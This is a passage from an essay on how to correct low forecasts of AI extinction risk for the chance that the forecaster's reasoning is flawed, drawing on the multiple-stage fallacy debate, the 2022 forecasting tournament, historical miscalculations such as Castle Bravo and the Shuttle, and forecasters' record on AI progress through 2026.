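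The 0.4% holds only if the list is right, so the formula applies directly. A reader who would have said 20% before seeing the paper, and who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the list is misconceived, would get a corrected forecast of 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.4%. Her corrected forecast would match the "<1%" in the paper's title only if she put the chance that the list is misconceived below about 3%.

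Sanders argued in the discussion that the estimate was already humble because the uncertainty at every step made the product so small. But doubt about each step doesn't allow for the possibility that the list of steps is wrong, and in a long chain it lowers the forecast. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%. At 70% they give 2.8%, and at 58%, the paper's own geometric average, they give 0.4%. Someone who hesitates more and gives each step 58% instead of 80% therefore gives AGI a chance about 27 times smaller.

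### The multiple-stage objection

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of advanced AI, objects to this whole way of forecasting. His example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each, or roughly 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's estimates gave him a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

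Yudkowsky thinks such chains go wrong in several ways. Each probability should assume that the earlier stages have succeeded, but people rarely adjust enough. If Trump has won four contests, Silver was wrong about him, so the fifth should look much easier. People also forget that an event may not require every stage. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the text, Trump collected so many delegates in Silver's fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never took place. Finally, people avoid probabilities like 90% because they sound overconfident, so listing enough stages can make almost any event look improbable.

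The ten-step chain looks most vulnerable to the objection that some stages can be bypassed. A critic in the forum discussion, whom Sanders addresses as Paul, argued that most of the steps are not strictly necessary. For example, better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and a more capable AI can work with worse robots. He compared the method to adding up five random quantities, each as likely to fall above its average as below. The total exceeds its own average half the time, but the chance that all five quantities exceed theirs is only about 3% (0.5^5). Sanders answered that the paper had multiplied conditional probabilities, as it should. Paul replied that conditioning does not help if the outcome can happen without some of the steps.

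Sanders and Paul came closest to settling this over the step about wars. Sanders explained that the 70% was the chance that no war would *delay* AGI beyond 2043, since most wars would not. Paul thought this made war one of many things that could delay AGI, and that the list should then also have included things that could speed it up. He seems right, and more careful estimates for the ten steps would not fix the problem, because it is in the structure of the argument.

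Some people defend multiplying long chains of probabilities. Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's calculation of the odds that freezing a body after death will allow its later revival. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had wanted a higher answer. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously, but he still thought the method was a good one. He also noted that businesses routinely multiply stages to predict how many visitors will become customers, and do better than if they guessed the total. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a reader quotes someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, which identified the superforecasters, as saying that its top forecasters used the method all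 the time. Kaufman asked for more examples before anyone called it a fallacy, and two disputed cases are indeed very few.

Sempere thinks a low number from a staged forecast of AI risk may come from a biased method, but may also be low because several separate things really do have to go wrong. For example, an AI would have to cause a great catastrophe, and that catastrophe would then have to kill everyone. He felt social pressure to treat the bias as proven, but thought it was more principled to give some probability to each explanation. Overall, he believes AI risk depends more on several things all going wrong than on any one of several things going wrong.

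This has some force for extinction, because the step from catastrophe to extinction can't be skipped. But listing many routes to disaster can also inflate the estimate, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one leads to disaster, and a worried writer can always raise the total by adding another.

Sempere's argument doesn't show that the risk is below 1%. He was arguing against estimates such as 80% by 2070, and his own figure was around 10%. Steps can also depend on one another. *What are the odds?* (2025) models humanity's safety as a series of protective layers, all of which have to fail, and argues that the relations between the layers make doom more likely than it first appears. Among other things, Sempere suggests that his forecasting group ask whether the model is roughly correct and how high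 the risk is if it isn't, which amounts to the formula for the argument-flaw floor.

The paper came out three months after GPT-4 and already reads as a product of that time, though its 2043 deadline is still far off. Sanders thought he and Paul disagreed most about how fast AI would improve itself, and said that if it improved quickly, the world might look more like what Paul expected. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so events have favoured Paul on this point. Sanders also cited self-driving cars, which learned more slowly than teenagers despite huge investment, as a sign of how hard it is to train AI in the physical world. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, but getting there took many years and large fleets, as his argument would predict.

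Even so, a reader who raises the first two steps, on algorithms and learning, to 95% each gets only 1.5%. The result is low mainly because of the remaining steps, especially the 16% for running costs. Anyone who wants a much higher figure has to reject that estimate or the chain of steps itself.

### How tournament participants reached their numbers

The superforecasters' 0.38% did not come from a calculation of this sort. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, looked at the reasons participants gave for their forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they report that the forecasters were speculating much as other people do and did not use quantitative models, least of all for what would happen once powerful AI existed. The 0.38% therefore looks like an overall judgement, so the double-counting reply can apply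 to it. It is harder to establish whether the forecasters had allowed for error.

A few participants have since volunteered accounts online of how they worked, some anonymously. These are individual cases, so we can't tell from them what was typical. One participant, who had signed up as a superforecaster, first put the risk of extinction from causes other than human activity at 0.01%, relying heavily on Toby Ord's book. Then someone mentioned alien invasion, the organisers confirmed that it would count, and the forecaster raised the estimate to 2%, two hundred times the earlier figure. The same person considered including the chance that we live in a simulation that someone will soon switch off, but found this too hard to handle and left it out. The original 0.01% therefore included almost nothing for possibilities the forecaster hadn't yet considered.

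An expert recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly by clearing up misunderstandings of the questions and partly by raising considerations they hadn't thought of. A biologist reported going along with everyone else on the AI questions. That is a kind of modesty, but it adds no independent judgement to the median. One participant, who was surprised to be counted as a superforecaster, remembered a teammate who believed extinction couldn't happen unless God decided to end the world. If the teammate meant it literally, that leaves no room for error, which Cromwell's rule warns against. Another participant, who dropped out, complained that it was tedious to reword a general scepticism about existential risk for each question.

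The published medians also suggest an upper limit on how much weight the superforecasters gave to the AI experts' view. After months of argument between the two groups, the experts' median for extinction was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A superforecaster whose own reasoning gave exactly zero, and who reached 0.38% only by allowing for the chance that the experts were right, would have given them a weight of about 13%. If her own reasoning gave anything above zero, the weight was smaller. For the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters, whose median was 0.088%, it was at most 3%. The superforecasters may have had good reasons to discount the experts, since people who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying it. Even so, these are small weights to give people who had spent far longer on the subject.

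Some scoring rules encourage forecasters to allow for error. Under the logarithmic rule, which many forecasting contests use, anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster with only a vague idea of a small risk does best to report the high end of her range. Experienced forecasters could have made this a habit. But the tournament's questions about 2100 rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts, so a forecaster had no reason to add a margin for error unless she expected the others to add one.

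### Accuracy at tenths of a percent

Even a forecaster who tries to allow for her own mistakes gets almost no feedback on whether the allowance is the right size. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for an event with one chance in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, and the two forecasters answer different sets of questions.

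The first forecaster is better by construction. But each would have to answer something like a hundred million questions for her to have a 95% chance of outscoring her rival under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Much of that number is due to luck in who gets which questions. If both answered the same ones, about a hundred thousand would be enough under the logarithmic rule. No human forecaster has a record nearly that long.

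A test using only unlikely events would be quicker. Among a thousand events that a forecaster puts at 0.38%, about four should happen, and if ten do, her forecasts were probably too low. But these would have to be ordinary events that resolve soon, and doing well on them would be weak evidence that she can forecast extinction. So a forecaster who says 0.38% and another who says 1% can have equally good records. When a superforecaster says that she has already allowed for error, her record can show that she generally does so sensibly at 20% or 70%, but not that she added the right few tenths of a percentage point here.

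### Whether any such number can be justified

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that nobody has grounds for any particular probability of extinction from AI. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence, and that forecasters of AI catastrophe should have to provide it too. They see only three ways to do so.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. This works when the new case resembles the old ones, but extinction through AI resembles nothing that has happened. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but we can't tell from these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to work from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because the physics is simple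 and they can use thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and politics. The remaining way is personal judgement, which on this view offers no explanation and relies on the forecaster's track record, but no forecaster has a track record on events so rare and so unlike the others.

If this is right, neither the 0.38% nor the minimum that critics set for the risk is authoritative. The critics' calculation needs the chance that the forecasters' reasoning is flawed and the risk if it is, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of this kind. They quote Bostrom's advice that a risk assessor should include her own proneness to error in her all-things-considered probabilities, and call it reasonable. But they point out that no model can give the chance that it is itself wrong, or the risk if it is, so anyone who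 takes the advice is guaranteed to be guessing. That includes a critic who says the risk must be at least 1%.

The chance that a forecaster's reasoning is flawed is somewhat easier to estimate than the risk of catastrophe if it is flawed. People have made many confident arguments and some have failed, so there are past cases from which to estimate the chance of a flaw, although someone still has to judge which of them resemble a superforecaster's reasoning. There are no past cases from which to estimate the risk if the reasoning is flawed, because that is the probability of an unprecedented event in a world that the forecaster has, by assumption, misunderstood.

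Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too high. They argue that people who already worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and that overestimating a rare event does little harm to a forecaster's score. Both points suggest some upward bias, but they don't show how large it is, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument, there is no way to measure it.

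They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or as a help to companies making private decisions. However, they argue that a government may not impose burdens on people, for example by restricting the release of open AI models, based on a number that no one can justify to those people. Lindley's probabilities weren't meant to meet that standard, since a person can have consistent beliefs about extinction without being able to give anyone else a reason to share them. But a policymaker who dismisses a 10% forecast on these grounds can't rely on 0.38% to show that the risk is small, because that number is no better justified.

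## Estimate the flaw chance from confident calculations that failed

A reader can estimate how often careful reasoning goes wrong by checking how past confident calculations turned out. Writers on catastrophic risk often begin with Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of 1 March 1954, in which the bomb exploded with more than twice the expected force.

### Castle Bravo

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Tritium is scarce and decays within years, so the designers at the Los Alamos laboratory planned to make it inside the exploding bomb from a dry fuel, a compound of deuterium and lithium. When a neutron hits a nucleus of lithium-6, the lighter of lithium's two natural forms, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, and the tritium can then fuse with the deuterium.

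About 40% of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers assumed was inert. They expected a lithium-7 nucleus at most to absorb a neutron and become lithium-8, which takes most of a second to decay, long after the bomb has blown itself apart. But neutrons from fusion have much more energy than those from fission, and a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The lithium-7 therefore supplied more tritium to fuse and more neutrons to split the uranium around the fuel.

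The extra energy came from the reactions that followed the breakup of lithium-7. Ord and colleagues attribute it to the decay of lithium-7, which isn't quite right, because lithium-7 is stable and breaking it up uses energy. But they are right to blame the failed calculation on the model rather than the theory.

The bomb's predicted yield was 4 to 8 megatons according to Ord's group, 6 to 7 according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and 5 to 6 according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The bomb produced 15 megatons, nearly twice the highest of these estimates.

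Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. It reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. On the island of Rongelap, a white powder fell on houses, food and drinking water, and children played in it, according to a document from the National Security Archive. The experimenters had misjudged the fallout as well as the yield. The particles were bigger and heavier than they expected, so they came down sooner, while they were more radioactive. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data (2013), calls the test the greatest single radiological disaster in American history. The public outcry helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

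Ord and colleagues cite the case because the designers were experts in a hard science who knew that a mistake could have very serious consequences, so the usual excuses for error don't apply. Writers who warn about AI cite it too, for example in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But the designers were predicting a yield, and none of these accounts gives the probability they would have assigned to 15 megatons. The case shows that experts can leave something important out of a serious calculation, but we can't estimate from it how often that happens.

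### The calculation that the atmosphere would not ignite

The same community of physicists had already made a calculation with far more at stake, and it was right. In the summer of 1942, while studying how to build a hydrogen bomb, Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would create heat without precedent on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and fuse their neighbours, until the whole atmosphere had burned. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how Robert Oppenheimer reported the danger to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run a chance of ending humanity. After more calculations, Teller and the others agreed that the danger had appeared only because his assumptions were very pessimistic.

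Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up an argument that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere in August 1946, a year after the first test. A fire spreads only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Hot air loses energy because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes easily because air is transparent to it. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, used the same point in a 1946 article to explain why the sun burns and the air does not. Radiation escapes from the sun very slowly, so the sun stays hot.

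Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had no measurements of how often nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately overestimated the danger. In their most pessimistic calculation, they assumed that every collision caused a reaction. The air still lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature, though just about 1.6 times as fast at the most dangerous one. Only a bomb much larger than any then planned could heat enough air to that temperature, and they found that in that case another effect would make the air lose energy even faster.

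Castle Bravo exceeded its predicted yield by a factor of more than 1.6, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the ignition calculation used pessimistic assumptions. Those assumptions protected against wrong values for the reactions the physicists had considered, but not against a process they had not thought of, as happened with lithium-7.

A comment on Bayesian Investor's *The Precipice* (2020), a review of Toby Ord's book, raises the same issue. The commenter remembered a 1943 study that had found a safety margin of about ten million, and asked whether the later mistake was anywhere near that large. The reviewer answered that the bomb had released 2.5 times the expected energy, which implied that lithium-7 had contributed about as much as lithium-6, when the designers had expected roughly none. Leaving something out of a calculation can therefore look like a modest error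 in the final result even when the estimate for one component was wrong by an enormous factor.

Konopinski and his colleagues were aware of the problem. In a later post on Restricted Data, Wellerstein quotes their closing remark that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself in the atmosphere. They thought this a distant possibility but called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

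Later work supported them. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that the oceans could ignite only if they contained twenty times more deuterium than they do, and that even then it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

The three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, often attributed to the scientists, may not have come from a calculation. According to a 1959 magazine article, Compton said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. But the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent reports in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that he could find nothing in the 1946 paper from which anyone could calculate a probability. Bethe told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his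 head" and that it was far too large.

High Modernism's *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, an essay defending the scientists against Ord's criticism, includes an interview in which Bethe agrees that he was completely certain before the first test that it would not ignite the air. Teller, however, told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, but that the risks had been greater at the first test because the scientists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein points out that this comparison also made Teller's case for the hydrogen bomb sound better. Nobody seems to have estimated the chance that the calculation was wrong.

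In *The Precipice*, Ord writes that the scientists got one of their two major thermonuclear calculations right and the other wrong. He says it would be a mistake to conclude that the risk of igniting the atmosphere was as high as 50%, but that the calculations were not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on. In his 2022 report, he says people should have demanded less than a 1% chance of a major error in the ignition calculation, yet physicists later made such an error in a similar case, when they knew more and had worked on the problem for longer. He adds that nobody outside the project had reviewed the ignition calculation because of wartime secrecy, and that the scientists had reason to want it to come out safe.

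The formula for the argument-flaw floor shows why Ord rejects 50% as the risk of ignition. Even if the ignition calculation had a 50% chance of serious error, the risk would have been only half the probability that air can burn, given that the calculation was wrong, and many errors would have narrowed the safety margin without removing it. Two cases are also far too few to establish a 50% error rate, and Ord picked one of them, Castle Bravo, because it went wrong.

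### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

The bomb's designers left out a reaction that existing physics could have described, but Ord and colleagues attribute Lord Kelvin's wrong estimate of the Earth's age to a gap in the theory itself. Kelvin assumed that the Earth began as molten rock and calculated how long it would have taken to cool by conduction to its present state. In 1862 he estimated 20 million to 400 million years, and by 1897 he had narrowed this to the 20 million to 40 million that Ord and colleagues quote. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than a hundred times his final upper limit.

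In 1895, while Kelvin was still defending his estimate of the Earth's age, his former assistant John Perry told him about a weakness in his model. If heat moves through the Earth's interior more easily than through its crust, for instance because the hot rock slowly flows, the planet could be billions of years old. Geophysicists now think this weakness explains more of Kelvin's error than the omission of radioactive heat, the usual explanation, since adding that heat to his model barely changes his answer.

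Kelvin's range for the age of the Earth narrowed over 35 years, but the true age was outside it the whole time. Refining his inputs made the estimate more precise without correcting the wrong assumption. A forecaster who moves from "below 5%" to "0.38%" after months of thought may likewise have refined her estimate without making her reasoning more reliable.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew 135 missions, so estimates of its chance of disaster can be checked against its record. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At the managers' rate, he noted, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

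NASA lost *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, two losses in 135 shuttle flights, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of at least two losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million. With the engineers' figure, it would have been about 39%.

Suppose someone had been 99.9% confident in the managers' figure before the first flight and had given the engineers' figure the remaining 0.1%. Two losses are about 430,000 times more likely on the engineers' figure, so by Bayes' theorem the odds would have gone from a thousand to one in favour of the managers' figure to more than four hundred to one against it. Keeping even that little doubt, as Cromwell's rule advises, would have been enough for the two losses to lead them to the better figure.

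Correcting for flawed arguments would have improved the risk estimate even before the first flight. A reader who gave the managers' reasoning a 10% chance of being wrong, and put the risk at 1 in 100 if it was, would have estimated the risk per flight at about 1 in 1,000. That is a hundred times the managers' figure, but still only about a fifteenth of the Shuttle's actual failure rate.

Shuttle engineers had data on how often engines crack and rockets explode, so they had grounds for their 1 in 100. Nobody has comparable data for the risk of extinction from AI if the superforecasters' reasoning is wrong. The Shuttle case is good evidence that an organisation can state a very low probability that is wrong by a factor of about a thousand, but weaker evidence about how to find the right one.

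### How often checked work turns out to be wrong

People remember these cases because something went wrong, so estimating a failure rate requires a large set of results collected without knowing which would fail. Ord and colleagues gathered several such sets, and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and the physicist David Bailey have each studied measurements in the natural sciences. The table gives the main figures.

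| What researchers checked | Share with an error | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, recorded retractions | 0.0063% | The journal withdrew the paper |
| The same, if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones | 0.1% to 1% | The journal would have withdrawn the paper |
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1% to 2% | The patient's dose was wrong |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% | Any mistake, mostly in rounding or copying |
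| Repeated scientific measurements | up to about 6% | Two results differ by more than five standard errors |

Recorded retractions give the lowest figure by far, because most papers get little attention after publication. The second row is a statistical model's estimate of the retraction rate if all papers got as much attention as those in leading journals, and it is 16 to 160 times higher. Even this estimate is probably low, because journals retract papers only for serious flaws that other scientists notice, so many papers with mistaken conclusions stay in print. Including retractions for misconduct raises the estimate, but 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest mistakes.

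Hospital dose calculations show how often people get simple arithmetic wrong when mistakes can kill. Ord and colleagues guess that people who assess risks are more careful than those who calculate doses, and make an error in about one in a thousand simple calculations. Even lower error rates add up over a long argument. One safety report for a particle collider needed about 30 steps, and a one in ten thousand chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance overall. But checking the arithmetic would do little to improve an AI forecast that has only a few lines of it.

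The flaw chance, e, covers only errors that matter to the conclusion, so the 11% is too high an estimate of e, just as the recorded retraction rate is too low. If each result had an independent 11% chance of containing a mistake, a paper with ten results would have a 69% chance of containing at least one. But a rounding error doesn't change the conclusion of most papers.

Measurements are the closest comparison to forecasts, because scientists who measure something also have to estimate how far off they might be. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge, who compiled the standard tables of physical constants, gave the speed of light as 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The accepted value is about 299,792, so his error was four times his stated margin. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Fischhoff reviewed historical measurements and recommended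 values such as Birge's and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors.

Part of a physicist's margin of error comes from statistics, and the rest is a judgement about what might be wrong with the apparatus or the method. Henrion and Fischhoff compared the physicists' record with psychological experiments in which people give ranges for quantities they are unsure of, and found similar overconfidence in both. This is the best reason to think that errors in physics are evidence about forecasters, who also have to judge how wrong they might be without being able to calculate it.

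Bailey's *Not Normal* (2017) covers 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. If errors followed the bell curve that scientists usually assume, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five standard errors less than once in a million comparisons. Somebody relying on that curve would have described such a difference as almost impossible. In the worst cases, Bailey found these differences up to 100,000 times more often, which would be around one in 18 comparisons. Most of the data did better than that.

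The scientists had published a value and a margin of error, and had not necessarily claimed that anything was a one-in-a-million event. That probability came from combining the margin with the bell curve. Low risk estimates often arise the same way, when someone uses a convenient mathematical assumption to extrapolate from ordinary experience to extreme events.

### What these records can support

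Successes get less attention than failures. When Fermi started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in December 1942, the chain reaction grew as he had predicted, with radioactivity doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes until he shut it down. Few people cite this as a success of risk assessment. They also rarely cite the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, in 1952. Its designers had calculated a yield of 7 megatons, according to *Author clarifies credit for H-bomb calculations* (Physics Today, 2015), and Carr's *Thermonuclear Explosions* (2015) gives the actual yield as 10.4. That error of almost 50% did not become famous. Castle Koon, a test a few weeks after Castle Bravo, gave only about a tenth of its predicted yield. A count of every bomb test would show that large errors in predicted yields were fairly common in those years and disasters were rare.

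Many flaws also don't change the conclusion. Castle Bravo's designers wanted to know whether a dry-fuelled hydrogen bomb would work, and it did. Their mistake reversed only the conclusion that the test was safe for people at a certain distance. When physicists repaired a flaw in the collider safety report, the estimated risk went down. A critic who wants to raise a forecast of 0.38% therefore needs the rate of errors large enough to make the forecaster abandon her conclusion, not the rate of all errors. He has to account for whether those errors made the forecast too low or too high in q, the risk if the reasoning is flawed.

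The biggest difference is that Bethe relied on a calculation, while a superforecaster relies on judgement. Bethe could use well-tested laws to show that the energy lost as radiation would exceed the energy released by fusion. A superforecaster who thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone relies on views about technology, politics and human behaviour that no one can test so directly, so her reasoning is more likely to be wrong than his was. But 0.38% is a much less ambitious claim than one in a million, and she may have several reasons for it, such as slow progress and the difficulty of killing every last person. These reasons may not be independent, though, since someone who is wrong about one may well be wrong about the others for the same reason.

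These records support a flaw chance of roughly 1% to 10% for a low forecast of AI catastrophe. A figure below 1% would mean that forecasts about an unprecedented technology are more reliable than published biomedical research under close scrutiny, and nobody has given evidence for that. The upper end is somewhat above the worst rate in Bailey's data. In Ord and colleagues' terms, a 10% flaw chance corresponds to 95% confidence in the forecaster's theory, 95% confidence in her model, and no arithmetic mistakes.

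Both the 1% and the 10% estimates are open to question. The 1% comes from a statistical model of retractions in a different field. The 10% comes from measurements that scientists could repeat, whereas nobody can rerun the century to check a forecast. Someone with only 80% confidence in each of the theory and the model would get a flaw chance of 36%, and the history of physics doesn't rule that out. A sceptic could also object that a retraction and a measurement outside its margin of error are different kinds of event, so combining them in one range makes it look more precise than it is.

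The floor depends heavily on which flaw chance in the range is used. At 1%, the floor can't reach 1% unless extinction is certain whenever the reasoning fails. At 10%, it reaches 1% if the risk of extinction when the reasoning fails is one in ten. Narrowing the range requires evidence of how well people have forecast AI, rather than how well they have measured light or built bombs.

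## Estimate the flaw chance from forecasters' record on AI

The 2022 tournament also asked about events only a few years away. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by 2025 and found that forecasters had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result AI reached.

| Result that AI reached | Superforecasters | Experts |
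|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were surprised too, since they gave none of these results an even chance. But the superforecasters were more surprised every time.

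Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. The superforecasters came closer on climate technology, for example. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 and the experts' was 600,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

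The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. AI experts may have done better because they understand AI better. But specialists may also tend to be optimistic about their own field, and that optimism may just have happened to be right about AI.

Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which counts in favour of the 0.38% because that is also a median, but it did not beat the trend rule. The no-change rule may have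 beaten most individuals, but it gives extinction a probability of zero, a forecast that would be correct every year until extinction happened.

### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

The tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so one might expect later forecasters to have done better. LEAP, the institute's expert panel, began asking about AI in the summer of 2025. One of its first questions was about FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that can take an expert days to solve. By April 2025, the best AI had solved 19% of them. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected AI to solve 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%.

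In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts like these with what had happened by October 2026. AI had solved 94% of FrontierMath by September, passing the experts' forecast more than four years early. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that those who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and only slightly so.

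Todd may have picked convenient examples, since he had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, though he lists his own misses too and also forecast FrontierMath too low. LEAP's figures confirm the FrontierMath miss but weaken another of his examples, the time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI completes 80% of the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes the time horizon figures. Todd writes that most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI got there in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. AI had therefore passed the public's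 forecast within weeks and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months to go.

Some forecasters did better. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, scored 421 people who had answered a survey by the website AI Digest. Most of them worked in AI or had studied it, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. The table compares some of their forecasts with later ones.

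| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% by end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% by end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% by end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion by end of 2025 (AI Digest) | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

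These worried forecasters were close on most of the technical tests, but they expected barely half the actual revenue. The survey doesn't show that worried people understand AI better, since those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

Forecasts about the wider economy have held up better. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. A sceptic about catastrophe can therefore accept that AI passes tests early and still think it will be slow to change the world. Fast revenue growth makes this harder to argue, because it suggests that customers are finding uses for AI faster than almost anyone expected.

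### The Millennium Prize problems

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for solving. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts, collected in August and September 2025, of when AI would solve one or substantially help to solve it. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

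On 20 November 2026, about fourteen months after the survey closed, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. He found it with the company's AI, Claude (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A computer can check every step of the proof, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. OpenAI had already announced a solution to another of the seven in September.

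LEAP's question, however, counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, which it does at least two years after publication. It can't accept the Riemann proof before late 2028, so everyone who gave a low probability for 2027 will almost certainly score well. Dan Mayland, interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, put the chance at 2% for 2027 because of this rule and at 40% for 2030, twice the median. Even the 2030 question could resolve against AI, since the Clay institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution.

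A forecast of "10% by 2027" alone doesn't show whether the forecaster doubted AI or was accounting for the rules. In LEAP, some forecasters with low numbers cited the waiting period, while others wrote that AI of the current kind couldn't do creative mathematics. The second group's reasoning was wrong, whatever score their forecasts eventually get.

Other forecasts didn't depend on the waiting period. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. These forecasters had already seen several years of surprises, all in the same direction, and had not corrected enough for them.

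### How much a surprise at 2.3% should count

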